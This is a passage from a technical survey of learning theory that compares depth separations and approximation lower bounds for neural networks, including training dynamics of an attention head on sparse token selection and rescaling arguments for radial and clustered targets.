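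The model is one attention head. In the simplest version, each position i has a code eᵢ with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, and the query is the sum of the codes of the positions in y. A single matrix W, which replaces the product KQᵀ, is used to compute the scores from the codes and the query, and V is again the output matrix. Both matrices start at zero, and gradient descent minimises half the population square loss, which starts at d/(2q).

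W and V together have more than T² entries, but the problem is so symmetric that training moves along a path with only two free numbers, C and α. At every step,

- the block of W that compares positions equals C times (I − J/T), where J is the all-ones matrix,
- the block of V that acts on tokens equals α times the identity,
- every other entry of W and V is zero.

Wang and colleagues prove this by induction. If it holds at one step, the gradient is the same for every position and every token coordinate, because the data distribution is symmetric across them. Terms that mix different coordinates average to zero.

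Each correct position then receives attention

s = 1 / (q + (T − q)e^(−C)),

which grows from 1/T at C = 0 towards 1/q as C increases. The rest of the attention, 1 − qs, is spread evenly over the T − q wrong positions. Half the population square loss becomes

L = (d/2) · [q(αs − 1/q)² + α²(1 − qs)²/(T − q)].

With step size η, one step of gradient descent changes the two numbers by

Δα = ηs(1 − α/α*),
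ΔC = η · αd/(T − 1) · s(1 − qs) · [1 − qα(Ts − 1)/(T − q)],

where α* = (T − q)s/(Tqs² − 2qs + 1) is the value of α that minimises L at the current attention.

α starts at zero, so the first step changes only α and not C. α then climbs towards 1 while attention is still nearly uniform. At that point the network outputs roughly the average of all T tokens, and the loss is (d/2q)(1 − q/T), a fraction q/T below its starting value. A small fully connected network could do the same, since this average is a linear function of the input. The average is a weak approximation that attention can improve. Once α is positive, C starts to grow, which raises s and makes C grow faster.

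The table shows values from the two equations for T = 200, q = 3 and d = 5, the sizes in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. The step size is η = 0.002, the largest their theorem allows. The step counts are approximate.

| Steps | Attention on the three correct tokens | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.83 |
| 2.0 million | 4% | 0.75 |
| 2.4 million | 10% | 0.46 |
| 2.7 million | 23% | 0.12 |
| 4.1 million | 45% | 0.018 |
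| 5.3 million | 53% | 0.010 |

The loss hardly moves for two million steps, and someone watching the run might conclude that the model cannot learn the task. Most of the improvement then comes within 700,000 steps. The loss is already small when only half the attention is on the correct tokens, because the other half is spread over 197 wrong tokens whose contributions mostly cancel. Meanwhile, α rises above 4, which compensates for the low attention on the correct tokens, and then falls back towards 1.

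Wang and colleagues split the growth of attention into two phases. Until half of the attention is on the correct tokens, C grows by at least η/(8T²) per step, so this phase takes at most on the order of T² log T/η steps. After that, C grows more slowly as the loss shrinks, but its growth per step is still at least of order ηqε/(dT²) while L is above ε. This gives an overall bound of about T²d/(ηε) steps, up to logarithmic factors.

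For the run in the table, that expression is 10¹⁰ at ε = 0.01, about two thousand times the number of steps the equations need. The proof uses the slowest growth that α could allow, but α stays close to α*. Late in training, L is then proportional to e^(−2C), and C grows by about 2ηL/(T − 1) per step. So 1/L increases by about 4η/(T − 1) per step, and reaching half the loss takes twice as many steps in total. In the experiments, 1/L also rises along a straight line.

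Codes of length T make the transformer wide. The main theorem instead uses random codes whose length is of order q log T, for constant q, and training uses the network's output averaged over fresh draws of the codes. A width of order d + q log T is then enough, compared with Td for a fully connected network. Two numbers again describe the path of the weights during training. The query now comes from a formula with a matrix inverse rather than a plain sum of codes, which makes its inner product exactly 1 with each selected code and small with every other. The model receives this query as input, so part of the selection problem is solved before training begins.

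### Logarithmic against constant depth

In their July 2026 comparison of depths, Ren and colleagues use the weighted sum of log₂ d levels described earlier, which runs from products of two inputs up to the product of all d. Each layer of their deep network receives the d original inputs and the features kept by the previous layer. The layer forms every product of at most two of these and gives each product a trainable weight.

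The algorithm trains the layers in order, with a fresh sample for each, and trains the weights within a layer one at a time. For each weight, gradient descent minimises the square loss with the others held fixed, and the algorithm sets the weight to zero if it ends below a threshold. In the first layer, only x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and the other first-level products correlate with the target, so the algorithm keeps only those. The next layer multiplies them together, and the results include x₁x₂x₃x₄. Training one weight at a time also removes duplicate features, because once one copy has fitted its part of the target, a later copy has nothing left to fit.

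At d = 1,024, a layer has about 2.1 million candidate products. A direct search through all products of four inputs would have to check 4.6 × 10¹⁰ candidates, and the top level is one of 2¹⁰²⁴ possible products. If the target were only the top level, it would be a parity, and the method would fail at the first layer, which would keep nothing because no product of two inputs correlates with the target. The lower levels let the method succeed, and they show how far training can get when it starts from a weak approximation.

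The sample size in the theorem is polynomial, but at d = 1,024 it exceeds 10³⁴ examples per layer before constant factors. Most of this is probably slack in the proof. The smallest coefficient in the target is about 0.014, and by a standard estimate, fewer than a million examples are enough to distinguish a coefficient of that size from zero among 2.1 million candidates.

For constant depth, the lower bound of 1/16 depends on limiting the spectral norms of the weight matrices. With small norms and a smooth activation, a polynomial of degree far below √d approximates the whole network, while at least a third of the target's mean square lies in degrees of √d and above. The theorem doesn't cover larger weights, which can produce sharper functions that need a polynomial of higher degree. Standard initialisation keeps the spectral norms bounded when neighbouring layers have similar widths, but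 the theorem doesn't guarantee that they stay bounded during training. The limit also tightens with depth, from d^(1/4096) for two hidden layers to d^(1/24576) for three.

The deep network's product layers make it very different from the shallow networks in the lower bound, so comparing them directly would be unfair. Ren and colleagues therefore convert the trained network into an ordinary one with two more layers. The converted network meets every condition of the lower bound except constant depth.

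Two other papers from 2026 prove that deep networks learn hierarchical targets but have no matching lower bound for shallow ones. One is the paper by Ren and colleagues on random hierarchy models, where the failure of shallow networks is still a conjecture. The other, *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026), shows that stochastic gradient descent, applied one layer at a time to a residual network, learns a very broad class of hierarchical models. For any circuit of polynomial size, the class includes a model with the circuit's output as one of its labels. By the standard of the third view, neither result yet shows an advantage of depth.

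### What the guarantees cost

None of the four theorems covers the way people usually train networks. The three about depth use procedures that don't train all layers together. Safran and Lee train only the output weights, Nichani and colleagues take one step on a middle layer, and Ren and colleagues adjust a single weight at a time. In the first two cases, the first layer computes random features and isn't trained. These proofs show that a deeper network can learn the target when a suitable procedure trains only some of the weights at a time, but not that ordinary backpropagation through all layers would find the same solution. Ren and colleagues name end-to-end training as an important next step.

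Wang and colleagues train both of their matrices together, but they rely on merging the key and query matrices. The merged form computes the same functions if the separate matrices are large enough, but it trains differently. With separate matrices, the gradient for each contains the other as a factor. If both started at zero, neither would change, attention would stay uniform, and L would never fall below (d/2q)(1 − q/T). The zero start therefore requires the merged matrix. Starting at zero seems to matter less than merging, because in an experiment with a random start, W and V converged to the same pattern as in the theorem.

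They also use exact population gradients, so their theorem gives a number of steps but no number of examples, and they list sample complexity as an open problem. The other three results give sample sizes. Exact gradients do allow a fair comparison with the second view, because the main impossibility theorem of Malach and colleagues also uses them. With exact gradients, gradient descent fails on the sawtooth and succeeds on token selection.

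It is harder to say how much of the answer the designer has built in. Ren and colleagues' layers form products, and the target is a sum of products. In the ball result, the output unit clips to exactly the two values of the target, and in token selection the query is already encoded for the comparison that attention makes. The network of Nichani and colleagues is the least specialised, and it most easily satisfies Safran and Lee's exclusion of ready-made answers. But every architecture suits some targets better than others, and each theorem specifies both, so the theorems are evidence about tasks that share the relevant structure.

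The third view is too strict if it requires a proof. Before Safran and Lee proved their theorem, Safran and Shamir had found in experiments that depth-3 networks learned balls better than depth-2 networks with many more weights. For the nearest-neighbour target in attention, there is a lower bound for small heads but no training guarantee for large ones. Even so, standard transformers with full-rank heads learned the target in 64 dimensions. Such an experiment supports a claim about ordinary training at a realistic size better than a theorem that requires 2 × 10¹⁶ hidden units. A proof is still needed to show that the advantage persists in every large dimension, because no experiment can test that.

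## Size of the bound compared with a trivial prediction

When a theorem shows that a class of networks "cannot approximate" a target, the best network in the class may barely beat a constant output, or it may have negligible error. A positive lower bound is consistent with either. The theorem that small fully connected networks fail at token selection is a good test case because the task is simple enough that their loss can be calculated exactly.

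### The bound for sparse token selection

In this task the input x consists of T standard Gaussian tokens of dimension d, and the target f(x, y) is the average of the tokens at a random set y of q positions (the query). Wang and colleagues prove that a fully connected network with at most Td − 1 units in its first layer has a population square loss of at least

(T − q) / (Tq(T − 1)).

The later layers may have any depth, width and activation. (The training loss in the previous section was half the square loss, but this theorem has no factor of 1/2.)

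The first layer receives the tokens through a matrix W with Td columns and at most Td − 1 rows. Such a matrix sends some vector v of length 1 to zero. Moving the tokens along v changes no first-layer unit, so it cannot change the output g either. Write the tokens as x = εv + x′, where x′ is perpendicular to v. Since x is Gaussian, ε is a standard Gaussian variable independent of x′. The target is linear in the tokens, so f(x, y) = εf(v, y) + f(x′, y). For fixed x′ and y, averaging over ε gives

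E‖g − f(x, y)‖² = ‖g − f(x′, y)‖² + ‖f(v, y)‖² ≥ ‖f(v, y)‖²,

because the cross term contains the factor E[ε] = 0.

The last step averages ‖f(v, y)‖² over queries. Split v into T blocks of length d, one per token, and let s be the sum of the blocks. A given position belongs to y with probability q/T, and a given pair of positions with probability q(q − 1)/(T(T − 1)). Therefore

E‖f(v, y)‖² = (1/q²) · [q/T + (‖s‖² − 1) · q(q − 1)/(T(T − 1))]
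= (T − q)/(Tq(T − 1)) + ‖s‖² · (q − 1)/(Tq(T − 1)),

and dropping the last term, which is never negative, leaves the bound.

### A tenth of a per cent

With T = 200, q = 3 and d = 5, as in the training run of the previous section, the bound is about 0.00165. The best constant output is zero, with a loss of d/q ≈ 1.667. Averaging all 200 tokens without using the query gives a loss of about 1.642. The bound is about 0.1% of either loss. A network that reached it would have a root-mean-square error of about 3% of the target's size, and most people would say it had learned the task.

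The transformer needs many training steps to get that low. After 5.3 million steps of that run, its square loss was still 0.020, twelve times the bound. At that point, the theorem does not show that the transformer has a lower loss than a fully connected network with 999 first-layer units.

The theorem strengthens a worst-case result from *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023), which introduced the task with one query per position and tokens of length at most 1. That result assumes that q is at most half the number of tokens and that the rank of W is less than half the number of token coordinates. Then the kernel of W contains a nonzero vector whose first q − 1 tokens are zero, and we can scale it so that its longest token has length 1. The network gives the same output for this vector and its negative. But if a query selects the longest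 token and the q − 1 zero tokens, the two targets are 2/q apart, so the network's error is at least 1/q on one of the two inputs.

The zero prediction is never off by more than 1 on this task, so with q = 3 the worst-case bound is a third of that prediction's largest possible error, which sounds far more serious than 0.1%. Wang and colleagues' version is logically stronger because it concerns the average input, but its number is much smaller because most queries don't involve the tokens that the network misses.

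### The cost of each missing unit

The bound is close to the lowest loss the architecture can reach, so its small size is not a sign of a loose proof. Suppose the later layers can compute any function g of the first-layer outputs. One first-layer unit can encode the whole query as a single number, and the other 998 can each pass on one token coordinate, which leaves out two of the 1,000. A missing coordinate affects the output only when the query selects its token, which happens with probability q/T, and it then adds 1/q² to the squared error. Leaving out k coordinates therefore adds k/(qT) to the expected squared error, or 0.0033 for two. If both belong to the same token, the output is exactly right on 98.5% of inputs.

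The bound is therefore tight to within a factor of two, and a slightly better network design removes that factor. One unit can carry both the query and a token coordinate if it adds a very large multiple of the query's code to the coordinate, since g can then recover both with almost no risk of error. The network then has to discard only one direction. If it discards the difference between the first coordinates of two tokens and keeps their sum, then s = 0 and the loss comes arbitrarily close to the bound.

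Wang and colleagues state the theorem for one missing unit, but the same argument covers narrower layers. If the first layer has m < Td units, W sends at least Td − m perpendicular directions to zero, and each adds its own term to the loss. The loss is then at least

(Td − m) · (T − q) / (Tq(T − 1)).

When m is between d and Td − 1 and g is unrestricted, networks can get arbitrarily close to this value. The table gives the value for T = 200, q = 3 and d = 5.

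| First-layer units | Lower bound on the loss | Share of the zero prediction's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.00165 | 0.1% |
| 990 | 0.0165 | 1% |
| 900 | 0.165 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.825 | 49% |
| 175 | 1.36 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.642 | 98.5% |

The last row matches the loss from averaging all the tokens, so with five units no network does better than that average.

The theorem's stated bound is tiny because it applies to the widest layer that the theorem excludes, and the bound is larger for narrower layers. The vectors in Wang and colleagues' transformer have 175 entries, five for the token and 170 for the position code. A fully connected network with 175 first-layer units has at least 82% of the trivial prediction's loss. The gap is larger if the networks are matched by number of weights. The transformer's two matrices have 31,500 entries, about as many as the weights of 31 first-layer units with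 1,000 token inputs each, and a network with 31 units has a loss of at least 1.60.

A layer of 1,000 units is easy to build. The layer needs only as many units as there are token coordinates in the input, so at this size the theorem rules out very little that an engineer would want to try. This requirement becomes a serious obstacle for long inputs. With 100,000 tokens of 4,096 coordinates each, the first layer would need about 4 × 10⁸ units and more than 10¹⁷ weights.

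### Bounds that stay near the trivial loss

A similar argument gives a bound in terms of the number of training examples. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, study a version in which the query selects one token and the label is that token's component along an unknown direction. The label has variance 1. They consider networks whose first layer is fully connected, trained on n examples until they reach a stationary point of the training loss with a penalty on the squared weights. For some choice of the unknown direction, the population square loss is at least

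1 − n/(Td),

however wide the network is. At a stationary point the penalty forces every row of W to be a combination of the n training inputs. W therefore sends at least Td − n directions to zero, just as a narrow layer would.

With 200 tokens of five coordinates each, the loss is at least 90% of the trivial prediction's loss after training on 100 examples, and at least 0.1% after training on 999. The bound gives no limit once the number of examples, n, reaches Td, which is 1,000 here. It applies to networks that a particular kind of training returns, and is not a bound on the approximation error, because a wide enough network can represent the target.

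Sanford and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 256 hidden units on 1,000 examples, each with 20 tokens of four coordinates. It generalised poorly, while an attention layer generalised well. Neither bound explains this result, because the number of hidden units and the number of examples both exceed the 80 token coordinates. The network may have failed because it had only one hidden layer, because it needed more data for another reason, or because training did not find good weights.

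For parities, the corresponding threshold is so high that the bound stays near the trivial loss at any practical size. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) bounds the number of features a linear predictor needs to approximate every function in a family. The 2ⁿ parities on n bits are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. Projecting all of them onto the span of D features preserves a total mean square of at most D, so the average parity keeps at most D/2ⁿ and some parity has a loss of at least 1 − D/2ⁿ. With 50 bits, reducing the loss to 0.99 on every parity takes about 1.1 × 10¹³ features. Kamath and colleagues note that their bound gives no information exactly when the allowed loss reaches that of the zero function, which is always available.

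### A large share of a very small target

Dividing the bound by the variance does not always show whether the error matters. If we divide a target by L, its variance and any lower bound on its loss both shrink by a factor of L², so their ratio stays the same. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, use this to question what the theorems separating depth 2 from depth 3 show. The targets in those theorems oscillate at a rate that grows with the dimension, and scaling them down until their slope is bounded makes them nearly zero. For instance, a sine of 2πd³‖x‖² divided by 2πd³ never exceeds 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ in absolute value at d = 100. Predicting zero is then accurate to six decimal places, even though a depth-2 network may still be unable to capture most of the target's variance.

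Safran and colleagues then prove that the difficulty largely disappears if the slope and the allowed error stay fixed. On the unit ball, depth-2 networks of width polynomial in d can approximate every radial function with slope at most 1 to within a fixed error ε at every input. However, the exponent in their bound grows as 1/ε⁹, which is a billion at ε = 0.1 before constants. They also prove, under the assumptions of the earlier separations, that the width cannot in general be polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

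They left open whether a non-radial target could give an exponential separation at a fixed error. A later paper with the same main title, *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2024), proves such a separation for a target of bounded slope on a domain of radius 1. The objection therefore applies to the radial examples, not to depth separations in general.

### Square loss and classification error

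Many targets in this literature take only the values 1 and −1, and people then care whether the output has the correct sign. Square loss can be a poor measure of this. A network that outputs 0.1 times the correct label has a square loss of 0.9² = 0.81, close to the trivial value of 1, but makes no classification errors.

Multiplying the output by ten fixes that example, and most network classes allow such rescaling. But the disagreement can remain even with the best scaling, as majority shows. Take an odd number n of independent fair bits with values ±1, and let the target be the sign of their sum. The sum itself is a linear function with the correct sign on every input. But the best linear predictor has a square loss of about 1 − 2/π, or 0.36, when n is large, because the size of its output grows with the margin of the vote, whereas the target is always 1 or −1. It is therefore true that,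 for large n, no linear predictor gets below a third of the trivial square loss on majority, but a reader might wrongly conclude from this that linear classifiers fail at it.

A prediction with the wrong sign has a squared error of at least 1, so the fraction of wrong signs is at most the square loss, and a small square loss guarantees good classification. However, a large lower bound on square loss does not by itself imply any classification mistakes.

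Some proofs give lower bounds on both square loss and classification error. A network whose output has P straight pieces changes sign at most once within each piece, so on Telgarsky's target with 2ⁿ alternating intervals it misclassifies at least 1/2 − P/2ⁿ of the inputs. For n = 40 and 10⁸ pieces, that is 49.99%, almost the same as random guessing. For linear predictors on general features, extending a lower bound from square loss to classification error seems much harder. Kamath and colleagues point out that a strong lower bound on classification error by their technique would resolve a long-standing question in circuit complexity.

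### Four figures to ask for

To judge a lower bound, a reader needs to know its value, the target's variance, the network size to which the bound applies and the input dimension. The table lists these for several results, using values calculated here and in earlier sections. The attention row assumes output matrices that are multiples of the identity, and the radial row uses M = 1 and A = 0.5.

| Target and network class | Lower bound | Variance | Network size | Dimension |
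|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token selection, fully connected | 0.00165 | 1.667 | 999 first-layer units | 1,000 |
| Token selection, fully connected | 1.36 | 1.667 | 175 first-layer units | 1,000 |
| Nearest of two candidates, one attention layer | 0.18 | 1 | 8 heads of rank 8 | 64 |
| Radial sine, depth 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 million hidden units | 200 |
| Sawtooth with 2⁴⁰ intervals, depth 3 | 0.9996 | 1 | width 10,000 | 1 |
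| Hardest parity, linear in fixed features | 0.99 | 1 | 10¹³ features | 50 |

A constant prediction is sometimes too weak a baseline. In the attention task, a layer that ignores y and outputs the average of the two candidates has a loss of 0.5. The bound of 0.18 for eight small heads is 18% of the variance, but 36% of that layer's loss.

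## Dependence on the data distribution, scale and weights

A lower bound on population square loss depends on the data distribution and the target, both of which are chosen by whoever proves the theorem. Some theorems also limit the weights of the weaker network. Critics of depth separations suspect that these choices, rather than the weaker network's missing layer, make the target hard to approximate. The distribution may be strange, the target may vary too quickly, or the weaker network may only need larger weights.

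### Trading radius, slope and accuracy

Let R be the radius of a ball around the origin that contains the inputs, and let ε be the lower bound on the loss. Let L be the slope of the target (its Lipschitz constant), which means that the outputs at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Safran, Eldan and Shamir, in the 2019 paper *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, show how to exchange these quantities for one another. There are two ways to reduce the slope from L to 1:

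- Divide the target by L. The radius stays at R, and the lower bound falls to ε/L².
- Replace f(x) by f(x/L) and multiply every input by L. The lower bound stays at ε, and the radius grows to RL.

Both hold because rescaling a network's input or output gives another network of the same size, so every network for the new problem corresponds to one for the old problem.

Neither operation changes the number RL/√ε. It is never below 1, because the constant prediction f(0) has a loss of at most (RL)². If RL/√ε stays bounded as the dimension d grows, scale cannot explain the hardness, but if it grows with d, the hardness could come from either the dimension or the scale.

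The number grows in the separations of depth 2 from depth 3 by Eldan and Shamir and by Daniely, whose targets are essentially radial. Safran, Eldan and Shamir prove that polynomial width is enough for radial targets once slope and accuracy are fixed. Their proof uses hidden units that compute exp(⟨w, x⟩) for random directions w. Each unit is a ridge function, but the average over all directions depends only on ‖x‖. Averaging about 36/ε² random units approximates it to within ε everywhere in the ball, in any dimension. Combining copies of the average at different scales isolates ‖x‖², ‖x‖⁴ and so on, and a polynomial in ‖x‖² can approximate any radial function of bounded slope.

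However, a function can be hard to approximate to high accuracy even if it doesn't oscillate. The cone max(0, 1 − ‖x‖) has slope 1 and a single peak, but under a heavy-tailed distribution, depth-2 networks need exponential width to bring their root-mean-square error on it below about d⁻⁶.

### Uniform inputs on a cube

For uniform inputs, the same conclusion holds even when the target is not radial. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* that depth-2 networks of polynomial width can approximate, to any constant loss, every target on the cube [−1, 1]^d whose slope is bounded by a constant independent of d.

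The main step is a short Fourier calculation. Suppose first that the target takes matching values on opposite faces of the cube. It is then a sum of waves that vary as sines and cosines of π⟨K, x⟩, where K is a vector of integers. Write a_K² for the mean square of the wave with vector K. Differentiating a wave multiplies its mean square by π²‖K‖², and the target's gradient is never longer than L, so

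π² · Σ ‖K‖² a_K² ≤ L².

Dropping every wave with ‖K‖ above k therefore adds at most L²/(π²k²) to the square loss. Each remaining wave is a ridge function, which a depth-2 network can compute with a group of parallel units. For fixed k, the number of remaining waves is polynomial in d. A general target must first be reflected across the faces, which doubles the period and raises the bound to 4L²/(π²k²).

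With L = 1, the variance of the target is at most 4/π², or about 0.41, in every dimension. In 100 dimensions, keeping the waves with ‖K‖² ≤ 4 gives a loss of at most 0.081 and takes about 32 million waves. By the same calculation, guaranteeing a loss of 0.01 takes all the waves with ‖K‖² ≤ 40, more than 10⁴⁰ of them. For any fixed loss the width is polynomial in d, but its degree grows in proportion to one over the loss.

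Hsu and colleagues prove this, along with nearly matching lower bounds, for networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only the output weights depend on the target. The lower bounds apply only to such networks. For the target sin(π(x₁ + … + x₂₀)) in 40 dimensions, a network with fewer than 3.4 × 10¹⁰ random units has a loss above a sixteenth of the variance with probability at least 1/2. But the target is a single ridge function, and a depth-2 network with about 40 units gets well below that loss if its first-layer weights can be fitted to the target, so the hardness in this example comes entirely from fixing the first layer.

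The approximation result also strengthens the second view. Hsu and colleagues point out that their construction can replace the depth-3 network in the main impossibility proof of Malach and colleagues. The proof then requires only that depth-2 networks fail to approximate the target, so its conclusion covers more targets, though still for uniform inputs and a fixed dimension.

If a distribution on the cube has density at most M times the uniform density, the loss under it is at most M times the loss under the uniform distribution. Polynomial width is therefore still enough when M stays bounded as d grows. An exponential lower bound on width for targets of constant slope and constant loss on this cube requires a distribution that concentrates its probability much more heavily.

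### Clusters in the unit ball

The 2024 paper *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, by Safran, Reichman and Valiant, constructs such a distribution, with radius, slope and loss all constant. The inputs have 4d coordinates and lie in the unit ball. The last 2d coordinates encode two d-bit strings, scaled down to fit in the ball. The target is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even.

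Scaling alone would make this target steep, because flipping one bit can change the output while moving the input by only 1/(4√d). The first 2d coordinates prevent this by giving each pair of strings its own address, at least 0.4 from every other address. The data distribution is uniform over small cubes of side 1/(12√d), one for each pair of strings. Any two cubes are at least 0.28 apart, so the slope on these inputs is at most about 3.6 for every d. The target does not depend on the addresses, and they are assigned at random, so a small network gains almost nothing from them.

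A depth-3 ReLU network of width 2d computes the target exactly. A depth-2 network with weights of at most C has a loss above 1/400 unless its width is at least exponential in d divided by a polynomial in C. This bound is only 1% of the best constant predictor's loss, which is about 1/4, but Safran, Reichman and Valiant note that their proof can raise it to nearly 1/16.

The proof converts a network with small average loss into one that is correct on every input. Any pair of strings can be randomized without changing the answer, by adding random strings to it, padding it with random bits and shuffling the positions. The resulting input is almost uniformly distributed, so a network with small average loss is usually accurate on it. Averaging the outputs over polynomially many of these randomized inputs gives a network that rounds to the right answer on every pair. The randomization only flips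 and permutes input bits, so it can be built into the first layer and the depth stays at 2. By a classical theorem on threshold circuits, a depth-2 circuit with bounded weights needs exponential width to be correct on every pair.

The limit on weights is loose, since C can be any polynomial in d, or even a slowly growing exponential. Stable gradient descent would take too long to reach larger weights, as in Safran and Lee's result for balls, so the limit matters much less for what training could find than for what a depth-2 network can represent.

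The distribution is the more unusual assumption. In 40 dimensions (d = 10), the small cubes fill less than one part in 10⁶⁹ of the cube [−1, 1]⁴⁰. A depth-2 network can approximate a smooth extension of the target well under uniform inputs and still be wrong everywhere in the small cubes, so the theorem is compatible with the result of Hsu and colleagues. Natural data are also far from uniform. Photographs, for example, make up a minute share of all possible pixel arrays, so we can infer little about them from a guarantee for uniform inputs. But natural data also don't resemble isolated cubes that each carry one value of a parity-like function.

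### A separation for every additional layer

Those results all concern depth 2. Safran's August 2026 theorem covers every fixed depth k ≥ 2 and puts no limit on the weights. For every dimension d ≥ 2 there is a target with values between 0 and 1 and slope at most 1, together with a data distribution, such that

- a depth-(k + 1) ReLU network of width at most Cd⁴ computes the target exactly, for a fixed constant C,
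- every depth-k ReLU network of width at most 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has a population square loss of at least 1/24.

For any target with values between 0 and 1, the constant prediction 1/2 has a square loss of at most 1/4. Here the target's values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the loss of that prediction is exactly 1/12, and the lower bound is half of that, 1/24. For k = 3 and d = 40, the bound applies to every depth-3 network with up to 6.9 billion units per layer. The depth-4 network needs about 2.6 million times the unspecified constant C.

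The proof starts with the simplest case, a network with no hidden layer. Such a network computes an affine function, and the best affine approximation to h₀(x) = 1 − |x₁| on the cube (−1, 1)^d is the constant 1/2, with a loss of 1/12.

A copying step then makes the target harder by placing 2^d tiny cubes near the corners of a larger cube, each containing an exact shrunken copy of the previous target. A map with one hidden layer makes these copies by sending each tiny cube back onto the full cube (−1, 1)^d, so the step adds only one layer to the deeper network. The new distribution picks a tiny cube at random and draws the input inside it from a shrunken copy of the previous distribution.

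Each ReLU unit in the first layer of a shallower network is affine on either side of one hyperplane, so it bends the function only in the copies that its hyperplane crosses. If the tiny cubes sat at the corners, one hyperplane could cross half of them. Safran moves each cube slightly so that no hyperplane crosses more than d of them. A first layer of width w then leaves at least 2^d − wd copies uncrossed.

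Inside an uncrossed copy the whole first layer is affine, so the second layer can absorb it. The network acts there as a network with one layer fewer, facing the previous target. By induction, after k − 1 copying steps,

population square loss ≥ (1/12) · (1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1).

At the largest width in the theorem, the bracketed expression is 1 − 1/(2(k − 1)). Its (k − 1)th power is at least 1/2, so the bound is at least 1/24. For smaller widths, the bound is close to the trivial loss of 1/12. With a million units per layer, k = 3 and d = 40, it is 99.99% of the trivial loss.

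Networks of depth k and polynomial width therefore cannot even weakly approximate the target. Under the second view, a deeper network is expected to fail in training in this situation, and the theorem does not guarantee that training the network of depth k + 1 will succeed.

### Why the inputs lie so far out

If one hyperplane crossed d + 1 of the tiny cubes, their centres would lie almost on a common hyperplane. To rule this out, Safran shows that any d + 1 centres span a simplex that isn't too flat. The centres' shifts are combinations of about d³ parities of the corner's signs, with rational coefficients. The determinant that measures flatness is then a non-zero fraction whose denominator is at most 2^(O(d³)), so its absolute value is at least 2^(−O(d³)). The cubes have to be small compared with this bound, so Safran sets their half-width to r = 2^(−C₀d³) for a constant C₀.

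Each step shrinks a copy, which makes it steeper by a factor of order 1/r. A final stretch of the inputs, using the second of the two rescalings above, brings the slope back to 1 but also moves every input to a distance of 2^(Θ((k−1)d³)) from the origin. Shrinking the inputs again would make the slope exponential.

Even in 40 dimensions, each copy is less than 2^(−64,000) wide before the stretch. Standard double-precision numbers have 53 significant bits, so a computer using them could not distinguish two inputs in the same copy.

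A better choice of centres could reduce the exponent, but this method can give an exponential lower bound on width only if the copies are exponentially small. Suppose N copies of half-width r lie inside [−1, 1]^d and no hyperplane crosses more than m of them. Projecting the copies onto the first axis gives N intervals of length 2r. No point lies in more than m of these intervals, because the hyperplane perpendicular to the axis at that point would cross all the corresponding copies. The intervals' total length, 2rN, is therefore at most 2m, so N/m ≤ 1/r. The argument rules out only first layers narrower than N/m, which must leave some copies uncrossed, so it cannot prove a width bound larger than 1/r.

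Exact computation avoids this problem, because the target can be hard at single points. Safran also gives a target on the cube (−1, 1)^d with slope at most 2√d that a depth-4 network of width O(d⁴) computes. The target has 2^(d−1) hard points, and no depth-2 network matches it on any neighbourhood of any of them. In a depth-3 network that computes the target, each of these points must lie on the hyperplane of some first-layer unit. If a point lay on no such hyperplane, the first layer would be affine near it, and the remaining layers would give a depth-2 network that matches the target there. No hyperplane contains more than d of the points, so the first layer needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units. This does not give a lower bound on population square loss, because a network could be wrong only in tiny neighbourhoods of the hard points.

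Sometimes a function is hard to compute only because exact values are required. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) gives a function of n bits that a ReLU network of constant width and depth n + 1 computes exactly. A ReLU network of depth D and width w can compute it exactly only if w^D is at least of order 2ⁿ, but a threshold circuit of polynomial size and constant depth can approximate it to exponentially high precision.

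### Heavy tails

Safran's theorem for k = 2 answers a question that the 2019 paper left open, whether depth 3 can be exponentially better than depth 2 on a bounded region with no limit on the weights. Eldan and Shamir's result also places no limit on the weights, but it uses a distribution with a heavy tail. Discarding the rare inputs far from the origin may not be enough to extend their result to a bounded region.

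Truncating the input distribution at a fixed radius doesn't preserve the lower bound, because the tail is too heavy. For large R, the probability of an input beyond radius R is about 0.2√d/R, so the expected value of ‖x‖² is infinite. The target is zero far from the origin, so a ReLU network whose output keeps growing there has infinite loss, however well it fits the target elsewhere. Eldan and Shamir's theorem holds for such a network, but the error may lie entirely in the tail. For example, inputs beyond R = 10⁶√d have a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A network that outputs 10,000 on all of them has a squared error of about 20 from this region alone. Discarding these inputs removes that error, and the theorem then gives no lower bound for the network. If the weights are unlimited, the output in the tail can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed cut-off is safe.

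The table compares the separations after rescaling them so that the slope is of order 1 and all or nearly all of the probability lies in the unit ball. The first two rows give the squares of the root-mean-square errors that Safran, Reichman and Valiant list, and the Gaussian row uses a typical input length of √d.

| Separation | Original data distribution | Limit on the shallower network's weights | Order of the loss bound after rescaling |
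|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir, depth 2 | Heavy-tailed | None | d⁻¹⁰ |
| Daniely, depth 2 | Two spheres | At most 2^d | d⁻⁶ |
| Radial sine, depth 2 | Gaussian | Limited contribution per unit | d⁻³ |
| Safran, Reichman and Valiant, depth 2 | Clusters in the unit ball | Below a fixed exponential | Constant |
| Safran, depth k | Clusters at exponential radius | None | 2^(−Θ((k−1)d³)) |

No row combines a constant bound with unlimited weights. The fourth row is good evidence that the architecture itself is the obstacle at depth 2, because the result requires neither a steep target nor high accuracy. For depth 3 and above, the last row gives the only exponential separation between fixed depths, and scale is essential to its proof.

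### The barrier from threshold circuits

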